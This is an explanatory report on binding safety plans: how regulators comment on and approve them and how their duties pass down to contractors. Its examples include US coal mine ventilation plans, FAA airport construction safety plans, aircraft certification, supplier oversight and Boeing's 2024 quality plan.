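# Binding Safety Plans: Regulator Approval, Comment on Drafts, and Contract Flow-Down

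## What is a binding safety plan with regulator comment?

A safety plan is a document in which a company states the hazards of its work and the measures it will take against them. The plan is binding when an outside party can penalize the company for departing from it. The full arrangement has five parts: a duty to write the plan, written comments from a regulator on the draft, formal approval, clauses that pass the plan's duties on to contractors, and a penalty for breach. Versions exist in coal mining, airport construction, aircraft manufacture, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power.

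*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) is an early theoretical account, proposing that government require each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances. An agency would approve the rules or send them back as too weak, and citizens' groups could comment. An internal compliance group would do most of the policing, and breaches of the company's own rules would be punishable by law. Braithwaite called the idea "impractical", using the quotation marks himself, and pointed to partial versions already in use in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) later used the term "management-based regulation" for the broader category of rules that require firms to plan, whereas older rules had prescribed their equipment or results.

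### Why the company writes it

A regulator can prescribe equipment when it oversees many similar plants with stable technology, and it can set a limit and leave the method to the firm when it can measure the harm cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer argue that company-written plans make most sense when neither condition holds. Meat processing is one of their cases. US inspectors used to inspect carcasses by sight and smell, which does little against bacteria, and laboratory results may arrive after the meat has shipped. Since 1996 the Department of Agriculture has therefore required each meat and poultry processor to find the points in its own process where it can remove or reduce a hazard, and to set limits there. Chemical accidents are even harder to regulate by results, because there is very little to measure before an accident happens.

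The company also knows its own hazards better than the regulator does. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug firm, Braithwaite found that headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when he was coming. Detailed government rules also take a long time to write and then become outdated. Once a rule specifies a technology, firms have less reason to look for a better one.

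A firm may know about a hazard without wanting to pay to remove it. Coglianese and Lazer model this as a two-stage decision: whether to plan, then whether to carry out the plan. Planning costs the firm $C_p$, and carrying out the plan brings a payoff $M$, which may be negative. The firm learns $M$ only by planning; before that, it has only an expectation, $E(M)$. It expects a penalty $P_1$ if it does not plan, and $P_2$ if it plans but does not carry out the plan.

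If $E(M) < C_p$ but $M$ turns out positive, a duty to plan is enough, because the firm will act on what it finds. If $E(M) > C_p$ and $M > 0$, the firm needs no law. Massachusetts relies on the first case in a statute that requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported completing at least some of the projects they had identified, though the figure is self-reported and counts facilities that completed only a few.

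They think the most common case is one where neither planning nor acting on the plan benefits the firm. The government then has to enforce both, and in the model a firm with a finished plan will carry it out only if $M > -P_2$. Punishing only the failure to act makes things worse, because a firm can avoid the penalty by not planning or by hiding findings that would be expensive to act on. This is a substantial part of the argument for having a regulator read the plan before the work starts.

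### The five parts in an example

Suppose a company runs a grain terminal, where dust in the air can explode, and a statute forbids welding at grain terminals without an approved plan. The company hires a contractor to replace a conveyor, and the contractor hires a welding firm.

Draft comment means the regulator's written remarks on a plan before the company submits the final version or the regulator approves it. Approval is the regulator's formal decision that the plan meets the rules; without it, the work cannot start or receive public funds. A flow-down clause requires a contractor to accept the plan's duties and pass them on to its subcontractors.

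| Part | Who owes what to whom | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to write | The terminal owes the regulator a plan for controlling dust during welding | There is no text to comment on, approve or enforce |
| Draft comment | The regulator gives the terminal written remarks: the draft sets a dust limit but names nobody to measure it | The gap surfaces at the final decision, when changes cost more, or after a fire |
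| Approval | The terminal owes the regulator a halt to welding until the decision | The terminal picks its own dust limit, and the regulator may see it only at the next inspection |
| Flow-down | The contractor promises the terminal to follow the plan and to obtain the same promise from the welding firm | The people holding the torch have promised nothing |
| Penalty | The terminal answers to the state; the contractor answers to the terminal, and the welding firm to the contractor | Following the plan becomes optional whenever it is expensive |

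Real schemes often leave out a part, usually approval, because it takes regulator staff time. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance but the United States did not. They attributed the difference to the US Food and Drug Administration's more limited resources. Some schemes address slow regulators with deemed approval, a rule that a plan counts as approved if the regulator misses its deadline. This protects the company from delay, but it also lets through plans that nobody has read.

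### Duties under statute and duties under contract

Now suppose the welders start work without measuring the dust. The regulator takes enforcement action against the terminal, which owes its statutory duty to the state. In this example, hiring a contractor does not relieve the terminal of that duty. The regulator does not have to wait for a fire or prove a loss.

The terminal can then claim against the contractor, and the contractor against the welding firm, but these duties are contractual. Under the rule of privity, only the parties to a contract can generally enforce it or be bound by it. The regulator signed neither contract, so it ordinarily cannot sue on either. The terminal has no contract with the welding firm, so it too must go through the contractor, apart from exceptions that courts have made for certain outsiders. Contractual duties also protect safety less reliably because the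 party owed a duty can waive it, and a terminal that is behind schedule has a strong incentive to do so.

Few contracts copy out a whole safety plan. They use incorporation by reference, which makes a separate document part of a contract by naming it there. Inyo County's *RWY 12-30 Surface Treatment Addendum No 1* (2024), for instance, added a construction safety plan as an appendix to a runway contract and asked bidders to tell their subcontractors about the change. (A request to tell subcontractors is weaker than a flow-down clause.)

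The technique fails when the reference is vague. A West Virginia opinion by Hutchison (2023) states that the contract must identify the other document clearly enough to leave neither party in doubt, and that a general mention is not enough. Courts differ on how strict to be. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor describes one court that required neither attachment nor specific language, and another that required identification "beyond all reasonable doubt". Hutchison adds that nobody can assent to a document that does not yet exist. That seems to pose a problem for a plan still in draft when the parties sign, so a careful flow-down clause would need to cover later versions expressly.

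### How an approved plan becomes enforceable: coal mines

US coal mining law applies most of these parts to private companies, regardless of who buys the coal. A 1969 statute requires the operator of an underground coal mine to adopt a ventilation plan suited to that mine and approved by the responsible Secretary, now the Secretary of Labor. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, from a dispute over an Illinois mine, the operator submits a proposed plan, the miners' representatives may comment, and a district manager of the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) either approves it or lists its deficiencies in writing. The operator may not put the plan into effect before approval.

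At first it was unclear whether a company's own document could carry legal penalties. In January 1974 an inspector found three doors in a Kentucky mine without the fire-retardant treatment that the mine's plan required, and on 1 February, after two extensions, he ordered the miners out. The mine reopened that afternoon, after the doors were treated. The operator argued that the penalties covered only "mandatory standards", and that a plan was not one. Wilkey (1976), in *Zeigler Coal Co. v. Kleppe*, conceded that the literal wording favoured the operator, but rejected that reading because it would have made every such plan, and many regulations, only advisory.

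His reasoning also limits the regulator. The operator can refuse to adopt a term and contest it at a hearing. A ventilation plan may cover only ventilation, methane and dust, and only conditions at that mine. A requirement that would suit nearly all mines belongs in a general rule, which is made by a slower procedure.

The Illinois dispute concerned who decides when MSHA and a mine operator cannot agree on a plan. MSHA had approved Mach Mining's ventilation system for two sections of its mine and refused it for a third. After calls, letters and meetings, the company announced that it would operate without an approved plan and received two citations for "technical violations". It had to contest those citations because the statute provides no direct appeal against a refusal. In 2013 the appeals court held that the reviewing commission should defer to the Secretary's judgment rather than decide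 the merits afresh, which gives the regulator strong leverage in any negotiation over a draft.

The regulator's bargaining position may weaken. MSHA (2025) describes an approved ventilation plan as having the force of law at the mine, with personal civil and criminal liability for staff who violate it. In the same document, MSHA proposes to end district managers' power to require provisions that the regulations do not list. It puts the number of new and revised plans at 774 a year, from about 215 mines, and estimates that half need revision at the district manager's discretion. Such a round figure looks more like an assumption than a count, and the agency asked for comments on it. MSHA argues that a manager who adds a term to one plan is making a new rule without statutory authority, a proper appointment or public notice. The claim about statutory authority seems hard to reconcile with the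 statute, which provides that a plan show "such additional or improved equipment as the Secretary may require". The agency reopened the matter for hearings in September 2026 and took written comments until the end of that month (MSHA, *Roof Control and Ventilation Public Hearings*, 2026).

### Three things easily taken for a safety plan

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The grain terminal's plan may simply set a dust limit and name the person who measures the dust. A safety case would have to show why a terminal that keeps to the limit will not explode, starting from the presumption that the terminal is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, and that critics think they give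 false assurance.

Outsiders write technical standards, which are the same for every firm. The difference between a standard and a plan is less clear in practice, because a regulator can prescribe a plan's contents in great detail. The US Environmental Protection Agency lists eight matters that a chemical plant's operating procedures must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections. Massachusetts requires little more than a good-faith effort to find and evaluate options. Vague criteria are hard to enforce without being arbitrary, but very detailed ones recreate the rigid rules that the plan was meant to replace.

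A voluntary commitment can have the same contents as a binding plan but lack legal force. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) compares the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Clean Air Act's accident-prevention duty. Both address a firm's internal management, but a trade association created the first and Congress enacted the second. Many safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments. These documents describe how frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, will assess and limit severe risks from those models.

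### Where the power to demand a plan comes from

What separates a binding plan from a promise is its legal basis, the power that lets government demand it. There are six main ones:

- Statute: the legislature orders a class of companies to have a plan, as with coal mines, and attaches penalties.
- Licence: the company may not operate without permission, and the regulator makes an approved plan a condition of granting or keeping it.
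- Grant: public money comes with the plan as a condition; according to the Transportation Research Board's *FAA AC 150/5370-2G*, federal guidance on airport construction safety becomes mandatory for projects that take money from the Airport Improvement Program.
- Purchase: a government customer, meaning a public body that buys the company's product or service, sets safety terms in the contract, as Los Angeles World Airports did when it bound a contractor to a federal safety circular.
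- Lease: government owns the land or seabed and makes the plan a term of using it.
- Settlement: a company accused of breaking the law accepts a plan as part of the price of ending the case.

Grants, purchases and leases work because the company wants something that government has. Purchase is the most convenient because the public body is a party to the main contract, so it can write the flow-down clause, withhold payment and sue in its own name. None of these methods can reach a company that sells nothing to government, takes no grant and rents no public land. Coal mining suggests that four of the five parts of a binding plan can rest on statute alone: the duty to write, the comment, the approval and the penalty. Flow-down is less certain, because a regulator who is not a party to the contracts has to find another way to make the company bind the firms that work for it.

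## How does an airport construction safety plan go from draft to contract?

Airports often rebuild one taxiway while aircraft use the next. Engines can suck in loose stones, food scraps attract birds, and a crane can block an approach path. According to Siskiyou County's *Construction Safety and Phasing Plan* (2026), the most frequent threats are work that strays into the safety areas around runways and taxiways, badly driven vehicles, and unmarked or uncovered holes and trenches.

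A US airport that uses a federal grant for work on its airfield must cover such hazards in a Construction Safety and Phasing Plan (CSPP), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve. (Phasing is the order in which the airport closes and reopens parts of the airfield.) This scheme has all five parts of a binding plan, including flow-down, which is uncertain under coal mining law. The FAA binds the airport through the grant, and the airport binds the builder, with whom the FAA has no contract.

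### The documents in force

The FAA's instructions to its project managers for reviewing a plan are in a standard operating procedure, ARP SOP 1.00 (FAA, 2013). Advisory Circular 150/5370-2 sets out the plan's required contents. Its current edition, G, is *Operational Safety on Airports During Construction* (FAA, 2017). FAA's *Airports Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs)* still listed the 2013 procedure as final in April 2025, and edition G was still on the FAA's list of circulars in early 2026. The procedure predates edition G and cites edition F by section number, but the FAA told its staff to use whichever edition is current, so the mismatch is mostly a nuisance.

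The duty to review safety plans comes from a separate order, the handbook for the Airport Improvement Program (AIP), the FAA's grant programme. The FAA is revising that order, and the American Association of Airport Executives (AAAE) sent it comments on a draft in August 2026. AAAE's *Regulatory Alert* (2026) lists delegating more decisions to field offices as one of the FAA's aims. District offices already review the plans, so that aim alone may change little.

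### Writing and submitting the draft

The airport's owner, which the FAA calls the sponsor, writes the plan, often with an engineering consultant. The sponsor is not allowed to leave the writing to the construction contractor. It first identifies the parts of the airfield that the work will affect and records which aircraft normally use them. Then it asks airport users, fire crews and air traffic staff which operations matter most, and arranges the work around those. Where that is impossible, the airport has to change the operations, for instance by keeping some aircraft off a runway or lowering their permitted weight because the runway is temporarily shorter. The FAA gives 19 headings for the finished plan, including phasing, contractor access, wildlife, buried cables and penalties.

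The FAA encourages airports to send an outline or draft of the safety plan when the project design is 25% to 30% complete, and asks for the formal submission at 80% to 90%. These milestones are optional. The FAA recommends submitting the plan 3 to 4 months before the call for bids for most projects, and 6 to 8 months before it for complex ones.

Safety planning starts early mainly to control cost. Bidders price what is in the documents, so adding a safety measure after the award requires a contract change, which the contractor can price without competition. Small jobs at quiet airports may need only one review, near the end of design. The FAA expects several rounds of review for larger projects, projects at commercial airports, and any job that temporarily moves the start of a runway.

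### Review inside the FAA

A project manager in the district office runs the review. The manager first skims the draft to see whether it sets the order of work, identifies the affected areas and shows them clearly on drawings. If not, the manager sends it back with reasons before any specialist reviews it.

The manager then compares the plan with the circular in detail. At an airport certificated for airline service, the manager must also send a copy to the airport certification safety inspector and allow at least 30 calendar days for a response. The inspector may review the plan, decline to review it, or ask for more time. If the 30 days pass without an extension, the manager may proceed, but the plan is not deemed approved. The manager still has to decide on it and write a letter.

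Specialists elsewhere in the FAA, and the military, usually read the plan at the same time. Air traffic staff check revised taxi routes and whether anything would block the control tower's view. Technical staff check whether the work could damage navigation equipment or its underground cables, and others check instrument approaches. The FAA tells managers to expect this review to take 45 to 60 days, partly because one office's assessment may depend on another's comments. For a project submitted 3 to 4 months before bids, that leaves roughly one to two and a half months for comments and rewriting.

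These specialists work from a general description, so they can identify possible effects but not measure them. To measure the effect of a crane or stockpile, the FAA needs its exact position and height, which the airport files on a separate form. An airport can therefore have an approved plan and still be waiting for an answer about a crane. Some projects also need a formal safety assessment, for which the manager may have to convene a panel to identify hazards and agree on how to address them.

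### Comments, reply and decision

The manager collects the comments and may drop any that have no basis in a standard, regulation or statute, that the plan already addresses, or that concern the finished runway rather than the construction. The manager sends the rest to the airport in writing.

The airport must return an annotated reply showing how it resolved each comment. If the reply does not address a comment, the manager takes the matter back to the office that raised it. The FAA keeps the comments, the reply, the final plan and its decision letter in the project file, so an auditor can find out who noticed a hazard and what the airport did about it.

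The letter must use one of three terms: approved, conditionally approved or disapproved. Conditional approval is for plans with a few minor gaps, which the FAA defines as low-risk omissions that the airport can easily correct. A manager in doubt should require the airport to correct and resubmit the plan. The FAA's sample conditions include lowering cranes when not in use and confirming before work starts that the runway closure notice is in effect.

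Another sample condition is harder to defend. It lets a manager approve a plan before the FAA has finished studying the construction equipment, provided the airport resolves any valid comments from that study. The airport then has an approval without knowing all of its terms, and it may already have asked for bids.

### Limits on the reviewer

Someone at the FAA has to read the plan, because the manager may not accept the airport's own certification that it complies. The manager and the safety inspector may require only measures based on an existing FAA standard, regulation or policy, though both can recommend others from their own experience. The inspector must cite the section that supports each objection and cannot approve the plan.

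District managers in coal mining have had broader power, and MSHA's 2025 proposal would narrow it to nearly what the FAA has. The limit protects airports from a reviewer's personal preferences, but it also means that a reviewer who spots a hazard the FAA has never written about can suggest a remedy but not require one. This is probably a small problem at airports, because the circular is detailed enough to specify where to put the yellow X on a closed runway, and the word "policy" is broad enough to give the reviewer plenty to cite. A regulator with few written standards could demand very little under the same rule.

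In its standard letter, the FAA states that the airport remains responsible for the plan's accuracy, completeness and technical content after approval, and that approval does not change the airport's duties under airport certification or permit a departure from any FAA standard. The airport must also correct any defect it discovers later. The FAA describes its review as a check for general conformance with the circular and warns airports not to treat it as quality control.

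This makes sense because the reviewer works from drawings, while the airport's staff can inspect the trench. If approval shifted the blame to the FAA, the airport would also have less reason to keep inspecting. The drawback is that the FAA can veto the plan without accepting responsibility for what it approves.

### From the approved plan to the contract

The airport puts the plan into the bid package and gives the FAA a copy of that version. Bidders can then price the measures, and the winner signs a contract that already contains them. This order mostly avoids Hutchison's problem of agreeing to an unfinished document. Inyo County added its plan late, by addendum, but told bidders that the revisions would form part of the contract, so anyone who bid afterwards should count as having agreed to them.

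Some details, such as the height of the cranes, the emergency telephone number and the type of barricade, are unknown until the airport has chosen a contractor. The contractor supplies them in a Safety Plan Compliance Document (SPCD), which follows the CSPP's headings. The contractor may not use the SPCD to propose different terms, and certifies in it that it understands the CSPP and will comply. It must also name the employees who will monitor compliance, keep at least one of them on site during active construction, and have copies of both documents available for subcontractors.

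The airport, not the FAA, approves the SPCD, and should do so before giving the contractor notice to proceed. According to TRB's *CSPP Process*, this is also the stage to confirm that the contractor's staff have been properly trained.

The FAA therefore has only indirect control over the contractor. Its approval letter requires the airport to ensure that the winning bidder prepares a Safety Plan Compliance Document (SPCD), to monitor the contractor's compliance with the approved plan, and to consult the FAA before any material change, such as reordering the phases. Because the airport is a party to the construction contract, lack of privity does not prevent it from enforcing the plan.

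A design–build project doesn't follow this order, because one firm designs and builds under a single contract that is signed before the plan exists. The FAA therefore has the contract require a plan and keeps the builder out of the aircraft operating area until the FAA finds the plan acceptable. It also warns that the design consultant in such a project works for the contractor, so the airport needs its own means of oversight. This approach is hard to reconcile with the FAA's later rule that an airport cannot delegate writing a CSPP to the construction contractor.

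### The clauses at Weed Airport

In August 2026 Siskiyou County, in northern California, issued a construction safety and phasing plan (CSPP) to bidders for a grant-funded reconstruction of taxiways and an aircraft parking apron at Weed Airport. The county attached the FAA circular and required the contractor to prepare a safety plan compliance document (SPCD) that complies with both the CSPP and the circular.

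The county enforces that order mainly through the schedule. The contractor has 45 days to complete the preliminaries, including getting the SPCD accepted, and the county will not issue the notice to start construction until they are done. Those days count towards the total contract time, and the contractor gets no extension if the county rejects a submission. A rejected SPCD therefore makes the contractor more likely to owe liquidated damages, which are sums fixed in advance for finishing late.

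The contractor is responsible for controlling suppliers and subcontractors "at all levels", and every subcontractor must be represented at the pre-construction conference. The safety volume does not require the contractor to copy the plan into each subcontract. Unless another part of the contract does, this is a weaker form of flow-down.

Many of the duties set specific distances or time limits that an inspector can check. Equipment and materials within 44.5 feet of the centreline of a taxiway in use must normally stay below the level of the taxiway. Standing rainwater must be gone within 24 hours. The contractor must respond to a call about dust or debris within 10 minutes during working hours and within 60 minutes at other times.

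The airport manager or the construction manager can stop work if they judge that a hazard exists or that someone is violating the intent of the safety rules. That decision is final, and only the airport manager can lift the stoppage. A worker who breaks a safety provision may not return to the restricted area without retraining and the construction manager's approval, and the county can have the worker removed permanently. The contractor bears the cost of any delay. The county can do all this under the contract without waiting for the FAA to act.

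The plan also contains mistakes. The county requires notice to the FAA for equipment taller than 15 feet in one place and 20 feet in another. The plan applies Nevada's vehicle code to traffic at a California airport, which suggests that someone reused text from another project. It refers the contractor to section 221 of edition G for protecting taxiway safety areas, but paragraph 2.21 of that edition covers lighting for night work. The number apparently comes from the older edition. A review for general conformance could easily miss such errors. The conflicting heights are the most serious, since a contractor with an 18-foot machine could cite either figure.

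### How the source of funds decides who reviews

The FAA does not review every plan for work of this kind. Table 1 of the 2013 procedure makes the review depend on where the work is and who pays for it. A CSPP is a requirement only for work in the air operations area, the part of an airport where aircraft land, take off and manoeuvre. Besides AIP grants, the table covers the passenger facility charge, a fee that airports may collect from passengers with the FAA's permission. The requirements for work inside the area are:

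| Source of funds and type of airport | Airport writes a CSPP | Project manager reviews it against the circular | Safety inspector reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP grant, certificated | Required | Required | Inspector's choice |
| AIP grant, not certificated | Required | Required | Not required |
| Passenger charge only, certificated | Required | Not required | Inspector's choice |
| No federal funds, certificated | One way to meet the certification rules | Not required | Inspector's choice |
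| No federal funds, not certificated | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Any amount of grant money puts the whole project under FAA review, so even a quiet airfield with a small grant needs approval. A busy airline airport that rebuilds a runway with its own money doesn't need approval, although an accident there could kill far more people. If an airport without federal funds asks whether the FAA wants a copy of its plan, the manager must reply that no FAA action is required.

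The FAA's duty to approve safety plans is tied to its grants. An airport that accepts a grant gives written assurances, and number 34 commits it to the FAA's policies, standards and specifications. This makes an advisory circular binding without a new regulation, and an airport that dislikes the terms can decline the money. But the FAA then has no duty to approve plans for work its grants don't fund, which makes little sense as a way of assigning reviewers according to danger.

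The FAA's documents are inconsistent about projects funded only by passenger charges. In 2013 the FAA treated a CSPP as a condition of using the charge. Its 2017 circular recommends that these projects follow its guidelines but does not require them to. Under either position, the project manager has no duty to approve the plan.

### What certification still requires

Airport certification under Part 139 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations narrows the gap, because it applies regardless of who pays for the construction. It covers airports with scheduled flights in aircraft designed for more than 9 passengers, or unscheduled flights in aircraft designed for at least 31. According to the FAA's summary, section 139.341 covers the marking and lighting of construction areas and the protection of underground utilities. The rules on safety areas, airfield lighting and signs still apply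 during the work, and the airport must keep a manual documenting how it complies.

A CSPP is an acceptable way to meet these duties, but not the only one. The inspector must check whether the airport has prepared a safety plan or an equivalent, and may visit the site or attend the pre-construction conference. An inspector who reviews the plan can object to parts of it but cannot approve or disapprove it. Under Part 139, the FAA can therefore enforce airfield safety through the airport's licence, but it cannot veto a plan in advance as it can when a project is funded by a grant.

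A separate rule, Part 77, applies even to airports with no certificate and no federal money. Anyone proposing construction that affects navigable airspace must notify the FAA, including for temporary objects such as cranes and stockpiles. The FAA then studies how the object would affect air navigation. It does not ask for a plan covering trenches, drivers or birds, and it considers a CSPP only a "best practice" for these airports.

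## How are aircraft makers, airlines and their suppliers bound?

The FAA can veto an airport's construction plan because it helps pay for the work. It lacks that leverage over aircraft makers, which sell their airliners mostly to private airlines and leasing companies, so it relies on three certificates. A type certificate approves a design, a production certificate allows a factory to build copies of it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that each finished aircraft conforms to the design and is safe to operate. Federal law forbids anyone to fly a civil aircraft without an airworthiness certificate, so an uncertified airliner has almost no commercial value.

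Boeing waited nearly a decade after unveiling the 737 MAX 7 for the FAA to certify it in August 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It could not deliver the larger MAX 10 until the FAA certified that model in October, after requiring Boeing to improve the flight control system. Customers had ordered 1,555 MAX 10s by then, according to *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026), a notice from the aviation research firm CAPA.

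### Agreeing on how to prove a design safe

The applicant and the FAA first settle the certification basis, which is the set of rules that apply to the design. It normally consists of the airworthiness standards in force on the date of application, plus special conditions that the FAA writes for features those standards did not anticipate. The applicant can also ask for an exemption, or argue that a different design gives an equivalent level of safety. Fixing the standards as of the application date protects the applicant from new rules partway through a project, although for an airliner this normally lasts only five years.

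The FAA set special conditions for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries because the existing rules did not adequately cover them. It proposed the conditions in 2007, took public comment and added them to the plane's certification basis. In January 2013 two of the batteries overheated and the FAA grounded the fleet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside one cell, and that the FAA had not noticed this omission.

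For each project, the applicant writes a project-specific certification plan that sets out how it will prove that the design meets each rule. The plan follows a guide that the FAA produced with industry. It also describes the design, lists the applicable rules, sets a schedule and specifies whether an FAA engineer or a company employee authorized to act for the FAA will decide if the proof is good enough. Before writing these plans, a company that certifies designs regularly may agree a Partnership for Safety Plan with the FAA. This covers their general working relationship across projects, including how they will hold each other accountable.

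One rule, for example, requires a wing to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, without failing, for at least three seconds. The applicant might propose loading a full-size wing in a test rig or relying on calculations backed by tests of smaller pieces. If the FAA doubts the calculations, the applicant needs to know before it builds the pieces and rules out a full-size test. FAA engineers therefore comment on the draft plan, and the applicant revises it until both agree.

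The FAA uses issue papers for significant disputes and unusual questions. Each sets out the problem, the FAA's position, the applicant's position and eventually a conclusion. FAA (2010) described them as a way to record "the negotiation and resolution of certification issues with the applicant" and keep the FAA's position consistent across offices. FAA (2014) replaced those instructions but kept their general purpose. An issue paper cannot create a new rule, and the FAA must normally give public notice if it wants a special condition. These limits partly address the objection MSHA now raises in coal mining, that officials make rules for one company in private. But certification plans are generally confidential, so outsiders do not comment on the method of proof, whereas miners' representatives can comment on a ventilation plan.

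Official testing requires further approvals after the plan is agreed. The FAA approves the detailed test plans, and inspectors check that the test article matches its drawings. After the company flies the aircraft and reports the results, the FAA authorizes the flight tests that count towards certification, sometimes in stages. In May 2026 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the company had permission for all the remaining flight tests of the MAX 7 and MAX 10, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*.

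A certification plan is binding in a narrower sense than an airport's construction plan. An applicant that departs from it risks producing evidence that the FAA will not accept, but the FAA does not usually fine the applicant. There is no deadline after which the FAA's silence counts as approval. Once the FAA has issued the type certificate, the approved design replaces the plan as the binding document, because every aircraft the company builds must conform to that design.

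### The software plan

Nobody can test every state of a large computer program, so aviation authorities also examine how the developer writes and checks it. Developers usually follow DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by RTCA, a US aviation standards organization. The FAA accepts it as one way of showing compliance but does not require it.

The amount of work depends on what could happen if the software failed. Level A is for software whose failure could cause or contribute to a catastrophe, and level E is for software with no effect on safety. A developer must meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do many of the checks.

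The developer starts with a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. It describes the system and the software, justifies the chosen level, and explains how the team will develop and verify the code. The developer must also disclose anything unusual in it, such as reused software or a tool whose output nobody will check by hand. DO-178C added a heading for supplier oversight, where the developer explains how it will ensure that subcontractors follow the approved plans. Separate plans cover development, verification, version control and quality assurance in more detail.

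The authority's reviews usually fall into four stages:

| Review | What the reviewer examines | What a comment can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The plans and coding standards | The method, before the team has written much code |
| Development | Requirements, design and a sample of code | The remaining development work, and any code that needs rewriting |
| Verification | Test cases, results and evidence of test coverage | The remaining tests, and gaps in the completed ones |
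| Final | Completed records and open problems | Whether the software is ready for approval |

The authority or its delegate can skip or combine reviews when the software is less critical or the developer has a good record. If a reviewer sees that the developer has missed an objective, the reviewer records a finding, which the developer must resolve. At the end, the developer writes a summary that discloses any departure from the original plan. The developer must explain each departure and persuade the authority that the software still complies, but a departure is not necessarily a violation.

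DO-178C is better at catching code that doesn't meet its requirements than at catching unsafe requirements. Finding unsafe requirements depends on the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, which was one of the failures in the original certification of the 737 MAX.

### From the maker to its suppliers

The closest thing to a safety plan in the factory is the quality manual. A company that wants a production certificate must describe its quality system in a manual, submit it for FAA approval, and then follow the approved procedures. The manual has most of the features that a certification plan lacks: its duties last as long as production does, and the FAA can penalize the company for ignoring them.

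Section 21.137 of the federal aviation regulations extends the system to suppliers. The 2025 text, as reprinted on CustomsMobile, requires the maker to have procedures to ensure that every product, article or service from a supplier conforms to the maker's requirements. The maker must also set up a process for suppliers to report faults they find after delivery. The rules printed alongside the FAA's *Issuance* (2014) require the maker to let the FAA inspect its factory and witness tests, including any necessary inspections or tests at a supplier's premises.

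These are the maker's duties. A supplier with no FAA approval of its own ordinarily takes them on by contract, so the maker has to write its drawings, inspection requirements and rights of access into its purchase terms, and it needs the supplier to impose similar terms on its own subcontractors. The FAA does not have to draft these clauses, and it can hold the maker responsible for a bad part whether the contract was carelessly written or the supplier broke it.

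An aircraft maker that is short of fuselages may waive its contract terms and repair defective fuselages itself, but it cannot waive its duty to the FAA. The finished aircraft must still conform to the approved design. Even so, repairs made out of sequence in a busy factory create new hazards.

### From the airline to its repair shops

Airlines often pay outside companies to maintain their aircraft. In 1996, a contractor's staff packed used oxygen generators without their safety caps and sent them as cargo on ValuJet Flight 592. The cargo caught fire, and all 110 people on board died. The NTSB blamed the contractor, but also the airline for failing to oversee its contracted maintenance and the FAA for shortcomings in its oversight.

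The rules for repair shops now bind both the airline and the shop it hires. An airline must have a maintenance programme, and the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires it to ensure that all work follows its manual, whoever performs it. Section 121.368, in the eCFR's *Contract maintenance*, sets further conditions for hiring an outside shop. The airline must be "directly in charge" of the more safety-critical work. Under the FAA's guidance, this means that the airline takes responsibility for the work and has someone available for questions and decisions, though that person need not be with the mechanic all day.

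The FAA rule also requires the airline to write procedures for all contracted maintenance that are consistent with its own programme and manual. The procedures must be acceptable to the FAA, and the airline must give the FAA a list of its maintenance providers and keep it up to date. In earlier guidance, the FAA (2010) told airlines to include clauses in their maintenance contracts on matters such as the adequacy of the shop's organization. The stated aim was for the shop to work largely as an extension of the airline's own maintenance department.

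A separate rule applies to the shop directly. According to the eCFR, a repair station with an FAA certificate that works for an airline must follow the airline's programme and the relevant parts of its manual. Section 121.368 imposes a similar duty for safety-critical work, and it also covers shops without a certificate. The FAA can therefore act against the shop without being a party to the maintenance contract.

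| Firm doing the work | What it must follow | Where its duty comes from | Whom the FAA can act against for a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport construction contractor | The airport's construction safety plan | Contract | The airport |
| Parts supplier with no FAA approval | The aircraft maker's requirements | Contract | The aircraft maker |
| Airline's certificated repair station | The airline's programme and manual | Contract and regulation | The airline and the repair station |

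The direct duty is the stronger form of flow-down because an airline in a hurry cannot waive it. It is also easier to impose on repair shops than on an aircraft maker's suppliers. Most of the larger shops already hold certificates that the FAA can suspend, while Boeing's supply chain has thousands of companies, and the FAA would need far more staff to deal with each of them.

### The plan Boeing wrote in 2024

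On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that a supplier's crew could repair rivets. Nobody recorded that the plug had been opened, and the aircraft left the factory without four bolts that should have held it in place.

The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. Boeing offered draft inspection instructions on 8 January and had to revise them after receiving comments, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). The FAA wanted data from 40 inspections before approving a final procedure, which every affected airline then had to follow before flying the aircraft again. Comment on the draft, approval and enforcement together took less than a month.

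In late February, the FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, gave Boeing 90 days to write the quality plan. It had to address the findings of an FAA factory audit and of an expert panel that had examined Boeing's safety culture. The six-week audit had found problems in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing processes, handled and stored parts, and controlled its products. The FAA gave detailed input during the drafting and checked progress after 30 and 60 days (FAA, 2024). Boeing presented the plan on 30 May in a three-hour meeting at FAA headquarters.

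The FAA required the plan to cover five areas: the safety management system, simpler procedures and work instructions, supplier oversight, employee training and communication, and internal audits. A safety management system is a company-wide method for finding, assessing and acting on hazards. Boeing also had to explain how it would measure results. Whitaker (2024) said in congressional testimony, *Implementation of Boeing’s Comprehensive Action Plan*, that Boeing had promised to protect employees who speak up and to keep work from moving forward until earlier steps were approved.

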